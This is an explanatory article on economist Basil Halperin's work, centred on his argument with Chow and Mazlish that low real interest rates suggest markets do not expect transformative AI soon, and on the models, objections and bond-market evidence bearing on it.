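# Basil Halperin's blog and his argument that interest rates reveal AI timelines

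## Basil Halperin, his website and the ideas behind the argument

Basil Halperin is a macroeconomist at the University of Virginia who studies monetary policy, economic growth and the economics of artificial intelligence, and has written about these subjects on his personal website for years. In January 2023 he, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish published an argument there and on the Effective Altruism Forum about what interest rates imply for the future of AI. They reasoned that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, people would see little point in saving because they would expect to be either rich or dead. Few people would be willing to lend, so long-term interest rates after inflation would be very high. Since these rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away, or investors have misjudged it and bonds are badly mispriced.

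The argument uses real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. A saver who earns 5% and expects prices to rise by 3% expects to gain about 2% in buying power, which is the real rate. Nobody observes expected inflation directly, so real rates are hard to work out from ordinary bonds. Inflation-linked bonds, called TIPS in the US, make this easier because their payments rise with prices. If prices rise by 10% over the life of the bond, an investor who lent $1,000 gets back $1,100 plus interest, so the bond's yield is already close to a real rate.

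Marginal utility is the benefit a person gets from one more unit of consumption, and it normally falls as the person gets richer. Halperin complains in a blog post that behavioural economists confuse this with loss aversion when they write for the public. He illustrates diminishing marginal utility with a gift of $100,000, which does far more for someone who owns $1,000 than for someone who owns $100 million. People who expect to be much richer later therefore have less reason to save now. The Ramsey rule expresses this as r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, g is growth, and σ is how strongly they want to keep their consumption even over time.

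Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Their 2023 paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, distinguishes aligned transformative AI, which pushes growth in world GDP above 30% a year, from unaligned AI, which causes human extinction. At 30% a year the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 35 years at 2%. An AI timeline is a forecast of when such technology will arrive, usually given as a probability for each year.

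The last idea is the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. Someone who reads in the morning paper that Google had a great quarter and then buys Google shares is too late, because the price has already moved. Halperin defended this idea on his blog well before he wrote about AI. In one post he applies it to restaurants, arguing that a place with wonderful food at a decent price will either raise its prices or take so long to find that the search cancels out the saving. In another he argues that widespread irrationality cannot distort share prices by itself, since a single rational investor with enough capital can keep buying underpriced shares until they are no longer underpriced.

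### From the economics blogs to Virginia

Halperin told the economist David Beckworth that reading blogs drew him to economics, and that the two got to know each other after he commented on one of Beckworth's posts, in the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The University of Virginia's *Basil Halperin* profile lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and economics from the University of Chicago and work as a data scientist at Uber. Stanford HAI's *Basil Halperin*, an earlier profile, adds a job as a quantitative analyst at the investment firm AQR and dates his MIT doctorate to 2024. The macroeconomists Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning chaired his dissertation committee. He then spent a year at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and moved to the University of Virginia in the fall of 2025.

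Halperin's entry in RePEc, a database of economics research, includes a large field experiment on the economics of apologies and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper with Ezra Karger and many others. But most of his theoretical work, and most of the blog, is about what central banks should do.

### Recessions, wages and prices

In one short post, Halperin argues that central banks cause all recessions, if a recession means output below potential. He compares a central bank to a thermostat. If a thermostat set to 70 degrees breaks on a cold day and the house gets cold, blaming the weather and blaming the thermostat are both correct in a sense, he writes, but blaming the thermostat is more useful because its job is to keep the house warm whatever the weather. Similarly, a central bank's job is to keep output at its potential and inflation on trend, so when output drops in a financial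 crisis, he finds it more useful to say that the central bank failed.

Much of this depends on how one uses the word "cause", as Halperin acknowledges when he writes that causality is "a property of the map, not of the territory". The substantive disagreement is over whether the central bank could have done better. He credits the New Keynesian school, whose models dominate at central banks, with the objection that one thermostat cannot set the right temperature in every room. He answers that if the bedroom is always too hot and the kitchen is always too cold, there is still reason to work on the thermostat.

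Most central banks target inflation. In a long 2021 post, Halperin argues that they should target wages instead, and he builds his case by asking why macroeconomists stopped basing their models on wages. Early Keynesian models assumed sticky wages, meaning pay that adjusts slowly. In these models, when spending falls and pay does not, labour becomes too expensive for employers, and workers lose jobs they would gladly have kept at a lower wage. Economists switched to sticky prices in the 1980s for two reasons. First, real wages did not seem to rise in recessions, although the sticky-wage models implied that they should. Second, Robert Barro had pointed out in 1977 that a wage that looks stuck this year may be part of a long-term understanding between employer and worker, in which case it does no harm.

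Halperin thinks neither reason holds up. Real wages should rise in a recession caused by tight money and fall in one caused by an oil shock, so their average change across recessions can be near zero even if sticky wages matter a great deal. Average wages are also the wrong measure, because hiring depends on the pay of new recruits. If a firm can offer them any wage it likes, the fixed pay of existing staff does not matter. Barro's point shows only that sticky wages might be harmless. Halperin also notes that many recent models assume sticky wages anyway.

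Scott Sumner, an economist whose blog The Money Illusion had long pressed a similar view of monetary policy, called the essay excellent in his post *Basil Halperin on sticky wage models*. *Basil Halperin on sticky wage vs. sticky price models* (2021), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, was more positive about the scholarship than the conclusion. Its reasoning was that if everything depends on the wages of new hires, and good evidence on those appeared only in 2020, the question is still open. That seems fair. Halperin himself calls it an open question whether new hires' real wages are too high after a monetary tightening, and the evidence he relies on most, by Joe Hazell and Bledi Taska, covers only 2010 to 2016.

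Halperin argues that a central bank that watched wages would have acted sooner in the 2008 crisis. Before and during the crisis, growth in Americans' total wage income was falling steadily while oil and food prices pushed inflation up. On September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the Federal Reserve voted unanimously to leave its interest rate at 2%, citing the risk of inflation.

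### The menu-cost result

Halperin's best-known work on monetary policy challenges the formal case for inflation targeting. In the textbook New Keynesian model, each firm has some random chance each day of being free to change its price and otherwise must wait, an assumption economists call Calvo pricing. Under this assumption, the best response to a change in productivity is to keep inflation stable. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin objects that Calvo pricing assumes prices are sticky without explaining why, and that it misses the fact that firms change prices more often after big shocks, as they did during COVID.

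*Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs*, which he wrote with Daniele Caratelli, instead assumes that any firm can change its price at any time by paying a fixed cost. The term "menu cost" comes from restaurants having to print new menus, but the cost can also be the time Walmart staff spend replacing price tags or an owner spends deciding what to charge.

Halperin explains the result with an imaginary town of 100 firms. One firm becomes more productive, so its goods should become cheaper relative to everyone else's, say by 10%. If the central bank keeps the price level stable, the productive firm has to cut its price by about 9.9% and the other 99 have to raise theirs by about 0.1% to keep the average unchanged. All 100 firms pay the menu cost, 99 of them to make a trivial adjustment. If the central bank instead lets the price level fall a little, one firm cuts its price by 10%, the others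 do nothing, and relative prices end up the same at a hundredth of the cost.

In the second case, output (Y) has risen and the price level (P) has fallen. In a baseline version of the model, these changes cancel out, so nominal GDP (P × Y), the total value of spending on output in current dollars, stays the same. The best policy therefore looks like a target for nominal GDP or, in the version closest to the 2021 post, nominal wages. When wages are steady, the 99 unaffected firms have steady costs and no reason to change their prices. Inflation should be lower when productivity is good and higher when it is bad.

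The strength of this argument depends on whether menu costs describe real firms. Halperin thinks they fit the data remarkably well, and cites Alberto Cavallo's collections of online prices, in which firms ignore small shocks and respond to large ones. He concedes that economists still dispute this, and that menu-cost and Calvo models often make nearly the same predictions about what the economy will do. They differ on welfare, where small inefficiencies matter. The Calvo model also has a reasonable defence, since a firm that finds it costly to check competitors' prices may sensibly do so on a schedule, say every six months. Sticky prices may also matter less than other frictions, such as sticky wages, debts fixed in dollars, or people who are slow to notice news. Nobody has compared them all directly. Halperin is reassured that each friction, modelled separately, supports something like nominal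 GDP targeting. He calls the policy "eclectically optimal", his own term.

*Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity*, a paper that Halperin hoped, as of March 2026, to release that summer, combines his work on monetary policy with his work on AI. If AI pushes up the real interest rate that keeps the economy in balance, a central bank that doesn't raise rates enough to match will cause inflation, and one that raises them too much will cause unemployment.

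### Newcomb's problem, Asian growth and a forecasting site

Halperin often connects subjects that seem remote from central banking back to it. The clearest example on the blog is his essay *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, a machine that predicts people's choices very accurately has prepared two boxes. One holds $100. The other, which is closed, holds $1 million if the machine predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Taking both seems right, because the contents are already fixed and the player gets an extra $100. Yet people who take only the closed box nearly always get $1 million, while those who take both usually get just $100. Some philosophers and AI researchers have concluded that decision theory needs rebuilding.

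Halperin replies that the question doesn't specify when the player is deciding. Taking both boxes is better at the moment of choice, but a player who could bind herself beforehand should commit to taking one, so that the machine predicts it. Economists call this kind of conflict between earlier and later preferences a time-consistency problem, and in 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described one that central banks face. A central bank wants the public to expect low inflation, but once the public does, the bank is tempted to create surprise inflation and enjoy the boom. The public foresees this, so it expects high inflation from the start. Halperin credits Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter with noticing, in a little-known 1982 paper, that the two problems have the same structure, with the public in the role of the machine.

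A reader on LessWrong, the forum where Halperin cross-posted the essay, accepted most of this and asked which general procedure an AI should run. Its builder is in the "beforehand" position and wants it to take one box when the time comes. Halperin thinks it is futile to look for a decision theory immune to time inconsistency, because such conflicts are a normal feature of the world. He would instead change the rules and incentives around the agents, which leaves the builder's question about as hard as before. He rated his confidence in the essay as "medium".

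Halperin has posted threads about how East Asia became rich. The standard account, which Paul Krugman popularised from Alwyn Young's data, is that Singapore, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea grew mainly by adding machines and schooling, with productivity explaining at most 30% of the growth. Halperin objects that when a country becomes more productive, its firms build more machines, and the usual method attributes the resulting growth to the machines. Measuring capital relative to output corrects for this. In logarithms, output per worker then equals A/(1 − α) plus α/(1 − α) times the capital-output ratio, where A is productivity and α is capital's share of income. If α is a third, a 1% rise in productivity accounts for a 1.5% rise in output per worker. Measured this way, productivity explains 50–75% of the growth in Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, but not in Singapore. In a companion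 thread from June 2024, he makes a similar case for China up to 2007 and then reports a sharp slowdown, with productivity growth falling from about 2.8% a year in the decade before 2008 to 0.7% in the decade after. He also mentions a standard dataset that contradicts this account, but leaves the conflict unresolved.

*Monetary Policy in 2050* (Halperin, 2022), a post about forecasting, comes closest to the interest-rate argument. It gives the background to a set of questions Halperin wrote in the spring of 2022 for Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. Cash always pays 0%, so savers would switch to banknotes if a central bank pushed interest rates far below zero, and this limits what the bank can do in a slump. Halperin asked, among other things, how often the United States will run into that limit by 2050 and whether it will abolish cash. On his question of whether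 the Federal Reserve will ever target nominal GDP or nominal wages, 25 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at about 48%.

Halperin found Metaculus surprisingly accurate on yes-or-no questions: events that its users rated 70% likely had happened 67.5% of the time. But he thought it an important shortcoming that users don't stake money. In a financial market, a trader who thinks a price is wrong can profit by trading against it, which moves the price towards what she knows. A better-informed Metaculus user can only add one more forecast to the others. Someone who holds that view would naturally look to large financial markets for a forecast of transformative AI.

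### From forum post to working paper

Chow and colleagues titled the January 2023 post *AGI and the EMH* and stated in the subtitle that markets were not expecting aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years. They described it as a blog post and showed scatter plots of interest rates against later growth, without running formal statistical tests. They called it the best existing evidence on AI timelines from the "outside view", meaning evidence that does not depend on a detailed model of how the technology will develop, and recommended treating it as one model among several.

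The academic version, dated November 1, 2023 and marked "preliminary", supplies much of what the post skipped. Chow and colleagues added professional forecasters' long-run inflation expectations for 89 countries and used surprises in patenting to get closer to identifying causation. They also worked through several families of economic model to check that the link between growth, mortality and interest rates does not depend on any one of them. The paper is also milder in tone. The post gave readers a choice between accepting longer timelines and betting against the bond market, while the paper's abstract concludes that watching real interest rates is a promising way to forecast AI.

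Its title at that point was *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, although it discussed shares, land and commodities only briefly. The co-authors later replaced "asset pricing" with "real interest rates", which describes the contents better. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an economics paper that builds on the idea, cites it under the new title as a 2024 working paper. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (January 2025), which disputes the argument, also uses the new title.

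## Why fast growth and extinction risk should both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's first premise is that real interest rates would rise whether people expected AI to make them rich or to kill them. A 2026 version of their paper still argues that both rapid growth and existential risk would raise long-term real rates, according to a Brookings working paper by Christensen and Rudebusch (2026).

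### Deriving the Ramsey rule

Suppose a saver is deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year. She discounts the future at ρ percent, so anything she enjoys next year counts for ρ percent less. Her consumption will also grow by g percent, and each 1% rise in consumption lowers her marginal utility by σ percent. A dollar next year is therefore worth about ρ + σg percent less to her than a dollar today, and she is indifferent about lending at that interest rate. At a lower rate, she would rather spend or borrow. If everyone does the same, people want to borrow more than others will lend, and the rate rises until r = ρ + σg.

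The formal version is the Euler equation:

u′(C₀) = e^(−ρ) × (1 + r) × E[u′(C₁)]

Here C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, u′ is marginal utility and E is the expected value. The left side is the utility given up by saving one more unit, and the right side is the expected benefit. If growth is certain and marginal utility is C^(−σ), taking logarithms gives the Ramsey rule.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. The implied rate depends a lot on σ, which economists usually put between 0.5 and 5. At 30% growth, that range gives real rates from 16% to 151%, while no real rate in the co-authors' 2023 data had ever passed 5%.

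Extinction risk raises ρ, because the chance of being dead is one reason to discount the future. A 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to ρ and so to the real rate. Chow and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone believes there is a 50% chance that humanity dies out next year and otherwise expects the same income as now. If she borrows $10 at 0%, she will repay only $5 on average. She should therefore want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%.

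The rule describes long-term rates. Over a year or two, a central bank can slow growth by holding the real rate above the level that would keep the economy in balance, so high rates and low growth go together. Over decades, prices and wages have time to adjust, and expected growth drives the rate. The rule doesn't require every household to anticipate AI. Chow and colleagues point to a model in which interest rates reflect the future because financial markets look ahead, even though consumers are short-sighted.

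### What an uncertain timeline does to a 30-year bond

The 31% figure assumes that everyone knows fast growth is about to begin. For a more realistic case, Chow and colleagues used a 2022 forecast in their 2023 post. The forecast was by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and its median date for transformative AI was 2040. They smoothed it into a yearly chance of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. They assumed a 15% chance that the AI would be unaligned and kill everyone, the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a now-closed philanthropic fund. If the AI was aligned, they assumed growth would jump from 1.8% to 30% a year.

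With these inputs, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there were no chance of transformative AI. Simple models like this are known to overestimate real rates, and even the 2.8% was higher than the actual rate at the time. The increase of about three points is therefore more informative than the level.

In the model, the interest rate depends surprisingly little on whether the AI is aligned, and far more on when it arrives. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, with the same yearly chance afterwards, adds 6.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and a 50% chance within five years adds 13.0.

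A back-of-the-envelope formula, which is not in the post, explains most of this. Suppose that once transformative AI has arrived, a bond's payoff is nearly worthless to its owner because she is either rich or dead. She then buys the bond only for the chance that AI hasn't arrived when it pays out. If p is the chance of arrival within T years, the payoff's expected benefit falls to 1 − p times what it would be without AI, and the yearly interest rate must rise by about −ln(1 − p)/T to compensate. The Cotra probabilities compound to about a 63% chance over 30 years, which gives −ln(0.37)/30, or 3.3 percentage points.

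| Timeline | Increase in the 30-year real rate, 2023 model | Increase, shortcut formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast | 3.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 50% chance within ten years | 6.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 50% chance within five years | 13.0 points | 13.9 points |

(In the first two rows, the yearly chance rises over time in the same proportions as in the Cotra forecast.)

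The shortcut slightly overshoots because AI that arrives just before the bond pays out leaves people little time to grow richer. Ten years of 30% growth makes them about 14 times richer, so with σ = 1 an extra dollar is worth a fourteenth as much to them. After only two years, it is still worth about 60% as much. If AI always meant extinction, the payoff would be worthless and the shortcut would be exact. With annual compounding, it gives 6.3%, the same as the model. Alignment makes so little difference to the pricing of a 30-year bond because the payoff is worth almost as little to someone 14 times richer as to someone who has died.

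By the same reasoning, a safe bond is most valuable in futures where people are still relatively poor. Those futures count for more in its price, so the interest rate is not a simple average of 3% and 31%. Once growth is fast enough to make the bond's payoff nearly worthless, even faster growth hardly changes the rate, which then depends mostly on how likely AI is to arrive before the bond matures.

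Under these assumptions, even a fairly cautious forecast raises interest rates substantially. Suppose someone in late 2026 gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. A 50% chance within 14 years, spread evenly, adds about 5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, if we also assume that full automation would bring explosive growth.

### If an extra dollar stays valuable

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. The economist Phil Trammell has questioned whether it must, showing that new goods can keep marginal utility high forever, even if consumption grows without limit. Halperin discusses this objection in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, using Trammell's example of a member of Genghis Khan's Golden Horde. The horseman could buy little with an extra dollar except another horse.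 People today are far richer, but an extra dollar can still be valuable to them because there is far more to buy.

Marginal Revolution published a version of this argument by Nicholas Decker in January 2025. Televisions have become better as well as cheaper, and in the future prices could stay the same while quality improves enormously. A dollar would then buy more enjoyment later than now, so people would want to save more, and the approach of AGI could push interest rates down.

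If new goods raise the value of an extra dollar by n percent a year, the Ramsey rule becomes r = ρ + σg − n. With σ = 1 and growth rising from 2% to 30%, n would have to rise by 28 points to cancel the effect on interest rates. A commenter on the forum post *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* had raised the same issue about the original argument, but doubted that the effect would be that strong. The commenter wrote that new goods have historically softened the fall in marginal utility without reversing it, and that most investors who expected AI to make them richer would probably expect the same again. On this view, a low interest rate is still evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon, though nobody can infer their beliefs directly from the rate.

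Life extension is the hardest case for this reply. Someone who thinks that $200,000 in 2045 might buy another 50 years of life has a strong reason to save. Halperin answers that with 30% growth, she would probably be rich enough to pay for it anyway. This answer fails if the treatment is very expensive or if her income doesn't grow with the economy. Halperin also cites the historical link between growth and interest rates across countries, though no country in that record has grown at close to 30% a year. He considers new goods one of the two or three best arguments against his thesis, and wishes someone would measure how much past growth came from new kinds of goods rather than more of the old ones.

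People may also care about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In the extreme case, a person's wellbeing depends only on the gap between her own consumption and the average. If AI makes everyone richer at the same pace, her marginal utility doesn't fall, so she has no reason to save less, and aligned AI doesn't change interest rates. Chow and colleagues accept this but reply that rates still rise if people care at least partly about the absolute level of their own consumption. If people instead compare their consumption with their own past consumption, growth still raises rates.

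A weaker link between wealth and marginal utility also leaves most of the effect on a long bond in place. With σ at 0.5 instead of 1, a person who becomes 14 times richer values an extra dollar only about a quarter as much as before.

### Risk and unequal gains

Uncertainty about growth gives people a reason to save in case things go badly. If growth varies around its average in a bell curve (after taking logarithms), the Ramsey rule gains a term:

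r = ρ + σg − (σ²/2) × variance of growth

So news about AI could raise expected growth and still lower the interest rate if it raised the variance of growth enough. With σ = 1 and no initial uncertainty, the standard deviation of yearly growth would have to rise to about 45 percentage points to cancel a 10-point rise in expected growth. With σ = 5, 20 points would be enough, because people who dislike uneven consumption more also fear bad outcomes more.

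Chow and colleagues tested one such bad outcome, in which the economy permanently stops growing. Even with a 20% chance of this by 2053, which they consider unrealistically high, the Cotra forecast raises the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points. They concede that disasters that impoverish people without killing them probably lower real rates, since the survivors will badly need their savings. An AI catastrophe that left most people alive but poor would be such a disaster, and neither of the paper's two scenarios covers it.

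Unequal gains are a more serious problem, because someone can expect the economy to boom and still expect to lose her job. Halperin says that people in San Francisco tend to react to AI either by saving more, because they are uncertain about the future, or by saving less. His Virginia colleague Anton Korinek has likewise talked about putting less into his children's college accounts.

A benchmark model by Iván Werning, which the 2023 paper uses, includes this kind of personal risk by changing the rule to r = ρ + σg − γ, where γ reflects the risks facing whoever most wants to save. If AI doesn't change γ, the real rate starts lower but rises just as much with growth. However, AI might raise γ and g together. Halperin replies that faster growth has not historically come with enough extra personal risk to lower rates, and acknowledges that AI could be different.

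His other reply is that rich investors count for more in asset prices than poor ones. In an example he gives on the podcast, ordinary people save from 2025 to 2030 because they fear unemployment, which holds interest rates down. By 2030 a small elite owns most of the wealth, and its fast-growing consumption pushes rates up until 2035. A ten-year rate averages the two periods, so it still reflects some of the boom. This only works if the elite consumes more. Halperin says that if it saved its gains instead, that would push rates down. Similarly, an economy of robots building solar panels in the desert would not affect interest rates through this channel if it never made humans richer. The g in the Ramsey rule is growth in people's consumption, which can differ from growth in output.

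Halperin also doubts that the economy could grow by 30% a year while leaving most people worse off. Inequality rose sharply in China over four decades of fast growth, yet the average person's life improved enormously. He may well be right about the eventual outcome, but people decide how much to save based on what they expect and how sure they are of it. Halperin says that how the gains are shared will depend on politics, and he notes that American workers who lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports got only limited help, even though the country as a whole could have afforded to compensate them. A worker who remembers this might reasonably keep saving.

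### Why Maresca's models disagree

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published one model in which AI expectations raise interest rates far above what Chow and colleagues predicted, and another in which rates fall.

In the 2025 model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human labour when it arrives, and richer households control more of the AI labour. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more wealth at that moment gets 10% more AI labour. Households therefore try to get ahead by saving before AI arrives. They save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. Since they all save the same amount, none ends up with a larger share.

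Without this competition, the model is equivalent to the growth half of Chow and colleagues' argument, and a timeline based on Cotra's forecasts gives a one-year rate of about 3.1% and a 30-year rate of 7.2%. Competition raises these rates to 9.9% and 12.2%. On a timeline from Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years, the one-year rate reaches 16.3%.

Interest rates rise even though everyone is saving heavily, because only capital, such as a stake in a business, gives its owner a claim on future AI labour, while bonds don't. Anyone who lends money gives up the chance to buy capital with it and so wants a high interest rate, even as the extra investment drives down what capital itself earns. If bonds counted towards a household's share of AI labour just as capital does, this reason for high interest rates would disappear.

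Maresca's 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, reaches the opposite result. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, which is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to more than 20%. The effect on bond yields is negative and fairly small at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly.

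The sign of the effect depends on who can buy which assets. The 2026 model includes workers who live on their wages and have no access to risky investments. They expect to lose those wages to AI and cannot buy a stake in it, so they put more into safe savings, in what Maresca calls "a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". In the 2025 model, everyone can buy capital, so bonds must pay high interest to attract buyers. The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher*, a July 2026 newsletter about both papers, quotes Maresca as saying that they "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

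The 2026 result is the most damaging of these objections, because it combines fast growth with low interest rates and relies on a fear that many workers plausibly have. But people shut out of the stock market usually have little money, so their extra saving would have to outweigh the behaviour of much wealthier investors who can choose freely between bonds and shares.

New goods, relative consumption and unequal gains do not affect the extinction half of the argument, because nobody would be left to use their savings. Precautionary saving can still offset the effect of extinction risk if people think they are more likely to survive without a job than to die. The 2023 post's odds, a 15% chance of misalignment and a 63% chance of transformative AI within 30 years, give a 9% chance of extinction. If aligned AI had no effect on interest rates, that risk would add only about 0.3 percentage points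 to the 30-year rate under the shortcut formula, too little to notice among the other things that move bond yields.

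## What bond yields, stock prices and investment show

AI can push interest rates in either direction in economic models, so it matters whether real rates have risen with expected growth in the past. This is hard to test with ordinary bonds, because researchers have usually had to estimate expected inflation from past inflation. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023, when US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year. A simple statistical model would have projected 3.7% again, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. A researcher using the model would have estimated the real rate one percentage point too low.

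Inflation-linked bonds remove the need to guess at expected inflation, but the US didn't issue them until 1997 and many countries never have. For a larger sample, the co-authors took the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations, which the firm Consensus Economics collects for 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of default risk, based on what investors pay to insure against default, because governments that might default pay high interest rates whatever their growth prospects. In one long historical series, measured real rates jump during the Napoleonic Wars, probably because lenders doubted that governments would repay them.

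### Growth and interest rates across countries

The simplest evidence is a set of scatterplots in the 2023 post. Each dot shows the real yield on an inflation-linked bond at the end of a year and average GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. The data start in 1985 for the UK, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the US. Higher yields generally preceded faster growth. Based on a line through the ten-year dots, the US real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 would imply growth of 2.6% a year, and the UK's rate of −0.2% would imply 0.7%. Chow and colleagues say this calculation takes the results "far too seriously".

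These plots contain far fewer independent observations than dots. The decades after 2005 and 2006, for example, share nine years, and the US data cover only a little over two separate decades. Growth in the four countries also tends to move together. Ageing populations may have lowered both growth and interest rates over the same period, which would produce the pattern even if neither affected the other. The co-authors found a similar pattern between nominal interest rates and nominal GDP growth in 39 OECD countries, with data going back to 1954, but they consider it weaker evidence because inflation affects both.

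The regressions in the 2023 paper use forecasters' growth expectations instead of the growth that followed. The coefficients show how many percentage points the ten-year real rate rises when expected growth rises by one point. R² is the share of the variation in real rates that expected growth accounts for.

| What the regression compares | Inflation-linked bonds | R² | Larger sample | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
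| Levels | 0.60–0.65 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50–0.99 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.23–0.42 | 0.01 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41–0.44 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Changes over five years | 0.40–0.63 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.04–0.08 |

(Each range covers one regression on expected GDP growth and one on expected consumption growth.)

Every coefficient is positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the regressions in changes more, because misjudging a country's default risk by the same amount every year would distort the level of its real interest rate but not the changes. If nothing else moves growth expectations and interest rates together, the coefficient estimates σ. The average across the regressions in changes is 0.53, at the bottom of the range economists usually assume. With that value, the Ramsey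 rule implies that a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to the real rate, compared with 28 points at σ = 1. A coefficient of 0.19 would still imply about 5 points.

Because the R² is low, a single interest rate can't give a precise growth forecast. If real rates rise by half a point, the cause is probably something other than growth. But R² also depends on how much expected growth varies, and ten-year growth forecasts change very little. If they shift by half a point and σ is 0.5, real rates move by a quarter of a point, which other influences on bonds can easily obscure. The effect of a 28-point shift in expected growth would be much easier to detect.

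That only helps if the relationship holds for such a large shift, and there is no way to check. To limit the influence of outliers, the co-authors dropped observations in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so their regressions on changes between surveys cover only small revisions to ordinary growth. The 2023 post includes a warning that a straight line may not be reasonable for a change as large as transformative AI. New goods, or a boom that leaves most workers behind, could weaken the relationship at 30% growth even if they had little visible effect on it at 3%.

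The regressions also don't establish that growth expectations cause the changes in interest rates. The 2023 paper was supposed to test this using patents, on the reasoning that an unexpectedly valuable batch of patents raises growth expectations for reasons unrelated to the bond market. But the section on this test contains only a one-sentence description and the words "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version, which appears in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), still includes the claim that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates, but doesn't mention patents. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Andrews and Farboodi summarise a June 2026 version and describe only correlations. They also note that earlier researchers, who used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation,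 found a weak or negative relationship between growth and real rates.

### Fear of death and saving

There is even less evidence on extinction. Chow and colleagues found "essentially zero" research on real interest rates and existential risk when they reviewed the literature for the 2023 post, so they relied on studies of how people behave when their own life expectancy changes.

Two of these studies come from Malawi. In one, a new AIDS treatment reached some areas before others, and people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. In the other, an experiment, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about how long they would live, and those people invested more in crops and livestock. In the US, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less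 likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

These findings support the basic mechanism, since people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. But none of the studies measured interest rates, and someone who expects to die early may still save for her children, which she would have no reason to do if she expected everyone to die.

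Fear of nuclear war is closer to the case of interest, but the co-authors have reported opposite results on it. In the 2023 post, they report that people who feared nuclear war more saved less. In the paper, they report that a higher perceived risk went with *more* saving, both in a 1990 survey of Americans and over the course of the Cold War. The paper's result would count against their theory.

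The post is right that fear of nuclear war is linked to lower saving. Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, analysed telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to save, after controlling for many personal characteristics. Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, found the same pattern across 19 rich countries in the early 1980s. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower.

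That is a suspiciously large effect from 19 data points, and countries whose people expected war probably differed in other ways too. In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) also found a large effect in US data over time, but did not consider it conclusive. Many people would survive a nuclear war, and some might save to prepare for one, so the effect of certain extinction could be larger.

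### Bond yields around AI releases

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Isaiah Andrews of MIT and Maryam Farboodi of Cornell, who measured how US government bonds behaved when AI companies released new models. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, from the model behind the first ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. They included major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models were most consistently near the top of a popular public ranking.

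According to the 2023 argument, long-term yields should rise if investors learn from these releases that transformative AI is closer. Yields instead fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after a release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which may be because outside experts often get early access to new models.

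A fall of 0.1 points could happen by chance, so Andrews and Farboodi also measured yields around 5,000 random sets of dates, with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases. When they looked 15 trading days either side of a release, the p-value was 0.039 after correcting for having tested many maturities. This means that a result this extreme would turn up about 4% of the time if releases had no effect. With 30 days either side, the p-value was 0.132, which is not significant by the usual standards.

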